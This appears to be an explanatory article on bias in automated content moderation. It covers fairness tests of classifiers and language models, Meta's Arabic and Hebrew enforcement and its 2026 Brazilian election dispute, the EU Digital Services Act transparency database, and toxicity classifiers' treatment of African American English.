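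Gaps between groups can also shrink when the statements compared use the same wording. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's 13 wrongful flags were on reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups.

Chance and Chang audited only the handling of reclaimed slurs, using 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had judged each use to be reclaimed or derogatory. The audit compared these judgements with the answers of eight language-model systems using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system. WildGuard, which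 its developers built mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt left this out. A second prompt that added this assumption and definitions of both uses brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. A real filter, though, often has no reliable information about who is speaking. All four models were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

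Giving it that information creates another risk, which is discrimination against the person writing the message. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to messages and found that four language models sometimes changed their verdicts. Most of the other tests can't detect this because they vary only the group a message is about.

### From test messages to a live platform

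Error rates from these tests do not apply to ordinary traffic. Twitch probably blocks far less than 16% of harmless chat, because most viewers are talking about the stream, while the test messages often mention minorities or contain insults. Researchers would need a random sample of actual chat to estimate the real rate.

The tests also covered only the filter. Twitch moderators can approve messages that AutoMod holds and delete ones it misses, but nobody did this in the test channels. The researchers did not test whether a flagged message leads to a strike or whether an appeal would succeed. The filter's bias may only delay harmless messages about gay people if moderators quickly approve them, but it could contribute to a suspension if the platform counts every flag against the user.

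Companies can also change a filter without telling anyone. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments within a few months and got consistent results, but by summer 2025 OpenAI described its text-only moderation model, the kind they had tested, as a legacy version. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeats its tests automatically to track such changes. It sends 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to OpenAI's moderation service every week and asks chatbots to repeat the same pages every two weeks. The text of each page stays fixed, so edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

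In August 2025, the system recorded a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat material about Israel, which OpenAI had not announced. The researchers had changed their procedure that month, but only by retrying some refused texts in shortened form, which should have lowered the count. They could not establish why refusals rose. The test also used Wikipedia pages, which are very different from users' posts, and refusing to repeat a page is different from deciding to remove a comment. Running Wang and Song's templates on the same schedule would test more directly whether an update had made a moderation model less fair.

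## Meta's enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew, and in Brazil's 2026 election

Outsiders can send test messages to a filter, but only Meta can see how its whole system treated real users, because it holds the removed posts, the reviewers' decisions and the strikes on each account. Such data were central to two disputes over equal treatment, one about Arabic and Hebrew posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, and the other about the two candidates in Brazil's presidential runoff of October 2026.

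### What BSR could see

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, the group that governed Gaza. Civil society organisations complained to Meta that it was restricting Palestinians' speech and that antisemitic content was increasing. The Oversight Board recommended an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy and business network, which published its findings in September 2022.

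BSR interviewed Meta's staff, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on decisions by people and software, which is access that academic researchers rarely get. But Meta supplied the data, and BSR did not consider them reliable enough to publish in detail, so readers can't check the size of any gap it describes. BSR also had no estimate of how many posts in Israel and Palestine broke the rules, because Meta had those figures only for whole markets, such as the Arabic-language one. BSR warns readers not to treat the review as an audit.

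### Two languages, opposite errors

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. In Hebrew, Meta's bigger problem was leaving up posts that broke the rules. But both kinds of mistake happened in both languages. Meta wrongly removed some Israelis' posts and restricted their accounts, and it missed some Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis.

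Wrongful removals per user can differ between two groups even when the false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts wrongly removed, is the same. Suppose 1,000 Arabic speakers write 20,000 acceptable posts about the conflict, and 1,000 Hebrew speakers write 5,000. If Meta wrongly removed 1% of the acceptable posts in each language, the Arabic speakers would lose 200 posts and the Hebrew speakers 50. BSR's comparison shows which users were affected by more mistakes, but not whether an acceptable Arabic post was more likely to be removed than an acceptable Hebrew one.

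The evidence for the finding about Hebrew is less direct. Meta had no measure of the violations it missed, so BSR relied on internal documents and interviews. The likely causes were that Meta had no working Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence.

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic. If it led reviewers to examine more Arabic posts, unequal review alone could have caused more wrongful removals in Arabic, as it did for group B on the invented platform.

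Reviewers of Arabic were probably also less accurate. Arabic has many dialects, and BSR thought that Meta might have sent Palestinian posts to people who did not understand the dialect or its context. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so its reviewers were more likely to understand the posts. Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions, and BSR concluded that the software had probably learned the reviewers' mistakes. This is label bias, as described earlier, but BSR did not publish error rates by dialect and asked Meta to investigate further. The caseload also rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in both languages.

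Meta's rules added to the imbalance. Its policy on dangerous organisations banned praise of Hamas and made no exception for Hamas's work as a government, so Palestinians could not share some ordinary political opinions. US lists of terrorist organisations, which influence Meta's own list, focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Better reviewers would not have corrected these problems with the rules. A contractor also added #AlAqsa to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

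BSR called these effects unintentional bias and found no evidence that Meta had meant to harm either group. A group of human rights organisations disagreed and, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. BSR depended on Meta's staff and data, so it could have missed deliberate bias. But the causes it identified could have produced unequal enforcement even if Meta had not intended it.

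### From wrongful removals to restricted accounts

BSR identified the "false" strikes that followed wrongful removals as a key problem because they reduced how many people saw a user's later posts. These strikes stayed on the accounts of people who did not appeal. Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it had ranked their posts lower in other people's feeds. Violations of the policy on dangerous organisations brought especially severe penalties.

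A small difference in the rate of wrongful removals can greatly change an account's risk of accumulating strikes. Suppose a journalist writes 220 acceptable posts during a crisis, each wrongful removal brings one strike, and the mistakes are independent. If reviewers wrongly remove 0.2% of acceptable posts, the journalist has about a 1% chance of getting three or more strikes. If they wrongly remove 1%, the chance is about 38%. A fivefold increase in the error rate thus makes three or more strikes about 37 times as likely. A model that used strikes to predict which accounts would break the rules would therefore be especially unfair to people who post often in a badly moderated dialect.

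### What Meta has changed

Meta (2025) reports that it has implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Meta counts a recommendation as complete even if it promised to carry out only part of it, and it had already carried out four of the 16 by the time BSR published its review. The most relevant change came in November 2024, when Meta began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its update contains no error rates from before or after the change.

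Meta dropped two other recommendations that would have made unequal treatment easier to detect. One was that whenever a post led to a strike, Meta should tell the user how it broke a rule, not just which category of rule it broke. Meta said it already did so in the vast majority of cases and had higher priorities than extending this to the rest. The other was to track how much hate speech targets each protected group. At the time of the review, Meta recorded the severity of hate speech but not which group it attacked, so it could not tell whether it was missing more antisemitic posts than anti-Arab ones.

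### Facebook's internal fairness tests

Facebook had the expertise to test for such gaps before BSR began its review. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at the company measured the trade-offs that models and human labelers make across groups. In moderation, the main trade-off is between removing acceptable posts and leaving up harmful ones.

Testing the labelers matters because comparing a model with their decisions cannot reveal their mistakes. Suppose a classifier agrees with ordinary reviewers on 95% of posts in each of two Arabic dialects, so it appears to work equally well in both. If experts in each dialect then check a random sample of the reviewers' removals and find that 4% were wrong in one dialect and 15% in the other, the classifier has learned from much worse labels in the second.

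Outsiders cannot run this test on Meta's data. They could post the same harmless sentence in two dialects from test accounts, or ask users for the removal notices they have received. Neither method would show what share of all acceptable posts Meta removes, or whose posts it has quietly moved down the feed. European disclosure rules cover moderation decisions that affect users in the EU, so they would help little in Gaza or Brazil.

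### The complaint in Brazil

In Brazil, a court demanded Meta's data in the middle of an election. On 10 October 2026, two weeks before the runoff, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign's main allegations were that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts and that its automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president" (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). The campaign had also been unable to pay for content on Instagram for nearly 24 hours, according to Williams (2026) in *Brazil, Meta fined 1.2 million*.

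Meta denied favouring either candidate. EconoTimes' *Brazil's Electoral Court Fines Meta $1.3 Million in Election Dispute* (2026) reports that the company attributed the payment problem to a global failure and acknowledged that technical errors had led it to deactivate some of Lula's advertisements.

On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later it found Meta's response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta then listed 17 measures, such as having a person review any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising accounts within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case, saying that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

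Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had still not fully complied. According to Correio do Brasil's *MPE indica que a Meta promoveu o desequilíbrio entre candidatos, no país* (2026), Meta had not supplied the required statistics on its AI tool or shown that it handled user reports about the two campaigns equally. The prosecutors also argued that Meta's tools had responded differently depending on the candidate, making "simple random failure" a less credible explanation.

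Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, or about $1.3 million. News reports give different reasons for the fine. Maia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*, reports that the judges objected to missed deadlines and incomplete information. ABC Color's *La justicia de Brasil condena a Meta por dar trato desigual* (2026) calls the fine a punishment for unequal treatment. The first explanation is more likely, because Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, also reports that Meta disobeyed the court's orders, and Williams writes that the judges did not find deliberate interference. The fine therefore doesn't show whether Meta's errors hurt Lula more.

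Other cases may still produce more evidence. Federal prosecutors sued Meta on 21 October after opening an inquiry into account takedowns. Lula's campaign asked the electoral court to bar Flávio Bolsonaro from office for eight years (Correio do Povo, *Lula pede ao TSE cassação e inelegibilidade de Flávio por 8 anos*).

### Random error or unequal error?

Meta's explanation and the prosecutors' objection could both be partly right, because a technical error can be accidental and still favour one side every time. Meta's image generator may have had such a fault. *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) reports that it produced campaign images for users who typed "Flávio" and his party's ballot number, but refused to produce images of Lula. Many Brazilians repeated the test with different prompts. The tool generated images of Lula for users outside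 Brazil, which suggests that Meta had set up a block for the election. Perhaps Meta carelessly set up the block so that it matched "Lula", a distinctive nickname, but not "Flávio", a common first name.

Anyone could have tested the translation tool in a similar way, by writing "future prisoner" after each candidate's name in many different sentences, since one mistranslation isn't enough to identify the cause. If the tool made the same mistake equally often for both candidates, the likely cause would be the resemblance between the Portuguese words for "prisoner" and "president". If it made the mistake only for Flávio, the name must have affected the result.

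The restrictions on advertising are harder to test from outside. Suppose each campaign ran 1,000 similar advertisements that followed the rules, and Meta wrongly blocked 12 of Lula's and 3 of Bolsonaro's. If every advertisement had faced the same independent risk, the chance of at least 12 of the 15 mistakes affecting Lula's campaign would be less than 2%. But if one fault disabled an account and blocked all 12 at once, they would count as a single error. Researchers would need to know how many separate faults occurred and how many advertisements each one blocked.

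Meta could have answered much of this with a complete log of automatic restrictions on both campaigns. The log would need to include when each restriction began, which system imposed it, how many posts or advertisements the campaign had running, and whether a careful reviewer later found a violation. To support the claim of a global payment failure, Meta could also show how many other advertisers had the same problem in the same hours.

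Raw audience figures are much weaker evidence. Dias reports the Lula campaign's claim that Bolsonaro's videos received 2.6 times as many views as Lula's, although Bolsonaro had fewer followers. Meta acknowledged a worldwide error in counting video views, which may have caused part of the gap. Meta later told the court that Lula's posts had reached 1.5 times as many people as Bolsonaro's on Instagram, according to Correio do Povo's *Meta diz ao TSE que posts de Lula alcançaram 1,5x mais pessoas*. That doesn't rule out unfair treatment, because a candidate with more followers would normally reach more people, and Lula's lead might have been larger without the restrictions.

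Users' complaints have a similar problem. CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that Dias directs, collected more than 1,100 reports of blocked accounts, lost features and sudden falls in reach. Over 90% came from Lula's supporters. Even if Meta had restricted equal numbers of people on each side, Lula's supporters could have sent that share of the reports by being nine times as likely to report it. They may well have been more likely to, since their candidate was publicizing the issue, though a ninefold difference would be large.

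The most direct evidence of unequal effects came from Meta's internal messages. According to Wallace, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that staff acknowledged in these messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Together with the image tests, the messages make it likely that at least some of the errors were worse for Lula, but they do not show that anyone at Meta intended the errors.

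### Language models in place of reviewers

Meta was meanwhile replacing many of its human reviewers with large language models. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports that the models had taken over about half of review requests by June 2026, and that Meta wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight. In *Why did Meta change its moderation system before Brazil's elections?* (Gouveia, 2026), a worker at Meta's Brazilian office describes mass layoffs of moderators before the election. None of this shows that language models caused the errors in Brazil, and the faults in payments, view counts and translation probably have other causes.

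Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. These averages could hide worse treatment of a small group. The table shows an invented case that matches both figures. Group A could be speakers of a common dialect and group B speakers of a rare one.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts reviewed | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that break a rule | 600 | 70 | 670 |
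| Violations caught by people | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Violations caught by the model | 510 | 40 | 550 |
| Acceptable posts removed by people | 750 | 80 | 830 |
| Acceptable posts removed by the model | 630 | 120 | 750 |
| All errors by people | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All errors by the model | 720 | 150 | 870 |

Overall, the model catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors. In group B, it catches 20% fewer violations and removes 50% more acceptable posts. The averages barely reflect this because B accounts for only a tenth of the posts. The models might instead help speakers of rare dialects most if Meta had few reviewers who understood those dialects. To show which is true, Meta would need to publish both kinds of error for each language and group, and explain who decided what counted as an error.

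A language model's mistakes may also be more consistent than people's. If one reviewer misunderstands a Palestinian idiom, the next may understand it, so someone who uses it in ten posts may lose only some of them. A model that misclassifies the idiom may remove all ten. The average number of errors could be the same, but the model's would fall on fewer people, who would then collect enough strikes to lose features or their accounts.

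### Wrongful bans

Many users say they have already lost their accounts to this kind of enforcement. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts several cases that The New York Times first reported. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. It rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review.

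Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. If the hackers posted such material, Meta could have identified it correctly but wrongly held Rodney responsible. Any judgement about an account carries this risk. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and contacted Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened.

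More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The petition and the individual stories don't show how often bans are wrongful, or whether some groups are wrongly banned more often than others. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about, so those cases are not evidence that the new language models are worse.

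On 17 October, Meta also suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta's spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of activity, and the next day said security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles and posts. The Oversight Board cited recurring failures in this case and in Meta's handling of Lula's advertising accounts, according to The Rio Times' *Meta Oversight Board Flags 2 Election Errors* (2026).

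Automated appeals could make such mistakes harder to count. In March, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in both the original decisions and appeals. If similar models do both jobs, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, and Meta's records will then show the wrongful ban as upheld on appeal. The number of successful appeals could fall even if the number of wrongful bans stayed the same.

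## The EU's database of moderation decisions

A Brazilian court had to order Meta to account for its treatment of two candidates, whereas the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose part of their moderation record routinely. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post or an account must send the user a statement of reasons. According to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, the statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule or law that the platform applied, why the content falls under it, and how the user can seek redress. The duty also covers demotion, or ranking a post lower so that fewer people see it. It does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or spam, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

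Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send these statements, stripped of personal data, to a public database. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals covering six months or more, so *Automated Transparency* (2024) called a record of individual decisions "revolutionary". The database opened in September 2023, and *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) reports that social media platforms filed 353 million entries in the first 100 days. In early September 2026 the European Commission, which runs the database, counted 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Many entries come from online shops and concern products rather than speech.

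Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including the risk of discrimination (Article 34), pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37), and give researchers access to data (Article 40). Reddit joined this group in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The latest risk assessments and audits have just come out, and Scott and Jahangir, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), call such documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". The audits check whether a platform complies with the Act. They are not fairness audits, and Article 34 does not require platforms to publish error rates for each group. The Commission can act against the largest platforms if they break the rules. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct its violations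 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

### What an entry can show

The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields in an entry. The table matches the most useful ones to questions about fairness.

| Question | Fields that help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does software make more of the decisions in some languages? | Language (optional), automated detection, automated decision | Cases that ended without a restriction |
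| Does the platform act faster in some languages? | Date of the post, date of the decision | When somebody first reported the post |
| Are sanctions harsher in some languages for the same type of violation? | Language, category, type of restriction, end date | How serious the post was, and the user's earlier violations |
| Do users' reports lead to more restrictions in some languages? | Language, source of the case | Reports that the platform rejected |
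| Does the platform wrongly sanction one group more often? | None | The post, the user's group, and the posts left up |

Answering even the first four questions depends on platforms filling in the language field. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites earlier research that found social media platforms often leave optional fields empty.

The European Commission's *Research API*, a guide for researchers, reproduces part of an entry that Amazon's store filed in July 2024. Amazon had disabled access to a listing and partly suspended its service, on its own initiative and after a partly automated decision. It explained that the listings did not meet the requirements of a German law on electrical equipment. The entry would be little help in testing whether Amazon is stricter with foreign sellers. It doesn't identify the product or the requirement it failed, and the database has no field for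 the seller's nationality and no information about similar listings that Amazon left up.

For the same reasons, nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the database. Suppose a social network files 1,000 entries for removing German-language posts and 1,000 for removing Polish-language ones, all citing the same rule. Suppose also that it mistakenly removed 20 of the 100,000 acceptable posts in German and 200 of the 20,000 acceptable posts in Polish. The false positive rates would be 0.02% and 1%, a fiftyfold difference, but the entries could be the same as if the rates were equal.

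The database can't be used to measure demographic parity either, because it lacks the total number of posts in each language. The country field is not a substitute, because it records where the restriction applies, not where the user lives.

### Vague reasons and missing entries

Article 17 requires reasons that are "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark for this precision, and cites research showing that most entries only mention a breach of the platform's terms. Brandes classified 25 entries from 25 platforms with a language model and checked its work. Eighteen contained no text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another wrote that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the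 date of the decision instead, so a study of delays would count this as same-day enforcement. The sample is too small to show how common such entries are.

Users can face the same vagueness in the statements they receive. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, complained that users TikTok had sanctioned often could not tell what they had done wrong, and so could not contest the decision effectively.

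Many decisions never reach the database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared 630 million entries from the second half of 2025 with the totals that eight platforms published in their own reports. The table covers restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The figures in the two columns should be about the same.

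| Platform | In the database (millions) | In the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | 0 | 20.87 |

In the database, Facebook restricts about 1,000 times as much as YouTube, but the ratio is about six in the companies' own reports. The missing entries also undermine comparisons within YouTube, because the database has fewer than 1% of YouTube's actions and we don't know whether those are typical. The exemption for spam might explain some of the missing entries, but Trujillo and colleagues could not establish the causes from the published data.

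X's entries are the least credible. X files entries only for illegal content, and it labelled almost all 218,000 of them as synthetic media, a category meant for artificially generated material. It also reported making almost all of these decisions manually on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The law requires platforms to file entries "without undue delay", but X's median delay was 31 days and TikTok's was 18.

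Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation on Facebook and Instagram, but the company marked none of the two platforms' database entries as fully automated. A fairness test comparing Meta's rates of fully automated decisions across languages would therefore show no difference, even if one existed.

The platforms' reports are closer to a fairness test, because Article 42 requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest didn't break its figures down by language or country. Arabic is not an official EU language, so this requirement would not have exposed the problems that BSR found in Meta's Arabic moderation.

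Overall accuracy would be a poor guide anyway, as it was for the hypothetical filter at the start. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% after rounding, but said its systems caught only 52% of violations. It also reported that 96% of the content its systems flagged broke a rule. If that rate applied to all 172 million restrictions in its report, about 7 million were mistakes. Platforms produce these figures themselves, and outsiders can't check the labels used to calculate them.

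### Automated decisions in Google's app store

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, built a tool that reads entries from the database and plots fairness measures over time. It can also raise an alarm when two groups differ by more than a chosen amount, ε. For two languages, a and b, the condition for an alarm could be:

|P(automated | language = a) − P(automated | language = b)| > ε

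This applies demographic parity to the question of whether software or a person made the decision.

Baumeister and colleagues used the tool to examine Google Play, Google's app store, in December 2025. Software made more than 90% of the recorded decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share varied widely and often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. They suggest that Google may have too few fluent moderators for some languages and may rely too heavily on software. They also suggest that the quality of moderation may depend on the language and the day of the week.

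The weekend pattern could reflect human reviewers' office hours. If software restricted 80 German items every day, while people restricted 20 on a weekday and 2 on a Sunday, the automated share would rise from 80% to 98% with no change in what the software did. German speakers would be worse off only if the delay in human review harmed them, or if Google used software at weekends for cases that it would otherwise have given to people.

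The difference between languages could arise because the database leaves out items that reviewers cleared. Suppose software and people each review 100 items in each language. Software restricts 90 in both languages, but people restrict 10 of the Italian items and 30 of the German ones, perhaps because more of the German items broke a rule. The automated share of restrictions is then 90% for Italian and 75% for German, even though people reviewed the same number of items in both languages. Baumeister and colleagues describe their measure as the likelihood that software moderates reported content, but the entries show only the share of restrictions that software made.

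German entries may also concern different kinds of content. If people handle most decisions about apps and software handles most decisions about user reviews, a language with more restricted apps will have a lower automated share. The paper also doesn't give the number of entries in each language. If there were only ten German entries a day, each with a 90% chance of being automated, the daily automated share would fall below 80% on about two days a month by chance. Chance would not easily explain a regular weekend pattern, though. The published code doesn't help settle these questions, because the appendix prints a criminal-justice example instead of the language test.

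Even a real difference in automation would not show which language Google treated worse, because software may make more or fewer mistakes than people. The pattern is a good reason to investigate further, first by comparing similar content and violations in each language, along with the number of entries for each day. If reviewers fluent in German and Italian had access to the items themselves, they could then check samples of restricted and unrestricted items without knowing whether software or a person had made the decision.

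### Privacy and researchers' access

Adding those items to a public database could harm the people involved. A removed post may identify its author even without a name, and platforms remove some posts because they expose somebody's address or intimate photographs. A field for each user's religion or ethnicity would be even more dangerous, and EU law restricts the processing of such data.

One reply is that much of the missing information isn't personal. For each language, platforms could publish the number of posts, the number that reviewers cleared and the number of successful appeals. Totals can still reveal something about individuals when a group is very small. Baumeister and colleagues want to add formal privacy guarantees to FairMon, which typically involves making small random changes to the published figures to hide whether a particular person is included. But these changes distort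 the figures for small groups the most, and speakers of rare languages may be the people whose treatment most needs checking.

Another reply is to give only approved researchers access to the sensitive material. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers researchers who want the content behind an entry to Article 40, which provides two kinds of access. Paragraph 12, which has applied since 2023, covers data that is already public. For non-public data, researchers must apply to a national regulator, which vets them and their project. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for this in July 2025 and opened a portal for requests that October.

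Platforms have often obstructed access even to public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Platforms have justified refusals by arguing that a project does not exclusively study "systemic risks" in the EU. According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, these risks include discrimination, so that argument should not block research on unfair moderation. For *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025), researchers could not use the Act's new access rules and instead relied on methods such as copying data from web pages.

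Researchers requesting non-public data must specify what they need, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that those who have been denied broad access may not know enough about a platform's systems to do so. The new rules require platforms to publish inventories of their data, but do not settle which categories they must share.

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) predicted that the first decisions on requests for data would come in late February 2026 and that the process would be slow. It is unclear whether any of these requests has produced data on moderation errors. Trujillo, Baumeister, Brandes and their colleagues all used public data.

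A useful request would ask for separate random samples of removed posts and posts left up in each language, because a single sample of all posts would contain very few wrongful removals. On the invented social network, careful reviewers who checked 500 removals in each language would find about 10 mistakes in German and 100 in Polish. They could then use the sample of posts left up, and the platform's total number of posts, to estimate the number of acceptable posts in each language and calculate its false positive rate.

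## Toxicity classifiers and African American English

Many of the fairness tests described so far need somebody to judge which posts really broke a rule. Those judges may misjudge one group's posts more often if they don't know its dialect. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for African American English (AAE), which many but not all African Americans use. AAE has its own consistent grammar, in which "She at the library" is a regular way to say "She is at the library". Its speakers also use some words in a friendly way when outsiders may take those words as insults.

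A toxicity classifier is software that estimates how offensive or abusive a text is. Its training labels often come from paid crowd workers rather than a platform's moderation record, but label bias works the same way in both.

### From annotators to classifiers

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced bias from annotators to models, using two popular collections of labelled tweets. The collections did not record the race of the people tweeting, so the researchers used an existing model to infer dialect from the words in each tweet. The model, trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data about race, estimates the probability that a tweet is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely crowd workers were to have labelled it "offensive" in one collection (correlation 0.42)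 or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier put tweets in a category that the crowd workers had not chosen.

| Category | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Oddly, the first classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). The two figures for AAE can both be correct only if crowd workers labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive. A classifier that labels nearly all AAE tweets offensive will usually match those labels.

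The 46.3% does not apply to everyday tweets, because the creators of that collection had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech. That figure may also include tweets that the crowd workers had labeled separately as "hate speech". Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on more ordinary tweets, including those of 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier gave Black authors' tweets an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors' tweets. When the researchers compared inferred dialects rather than stated race in a larger set, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap by race is probably smaller because many African Americans often write in other varieties of English. Both comparisons assume that the groups' tweets are actually equally offensive.

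None of this shows that the crowd workers were wrong, but when the researchers had new workers rate 1,351 tweets, the ratings depended partly on what the workers were told. Some saw only the tweet, while others were also told its likely dialect or that its author was probably Black. In 42.5% of ratings of AAE tweets made without this extra information, workers judged that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they knew the author's likely race. The share of ratings in which workers were personally offended fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with information about race, but the smaller drop with information about dialect could be due to chance.

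The instructions also told these workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some workers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment shows that context affected the labels, but it doesn't show which set of labels was correct.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found similar bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets, so the problem was not limited to two collections.

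### Newer classifiers and language models

The classifiers from 2019 are obsolete. Perspective API, the commercial service that Sap and colleagues also tested, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down on 31 December 2026.

But older open models are still available. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran one of them, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The model's average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and it flagged more AAE tweets at every cut-off between the extremes. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless and did not match them by content, so some of the gap could come from a difference in how many real insults each set contained.

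*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the same messages written in both dialects. The 20 messages expressed frustration or confrontation, and the versions differed only in features such as "ain't" and double negatives. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each message was toxic. Eighteen models labeled the AAE version toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Every model was also more likely to label the AAE version angry. Reclaimed slurs can't explain these gaps, because the two versions had the same content. However, 20 invented messages are a small sample, and several of the companies have since released newer models.

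Models can also miss friendliness in AAE. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that two language models, including GPT-4o mini, missed joy in AAE tweets about 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English. The study did not test moderation, but a model that labels banter as anger could easily label it as abuse.

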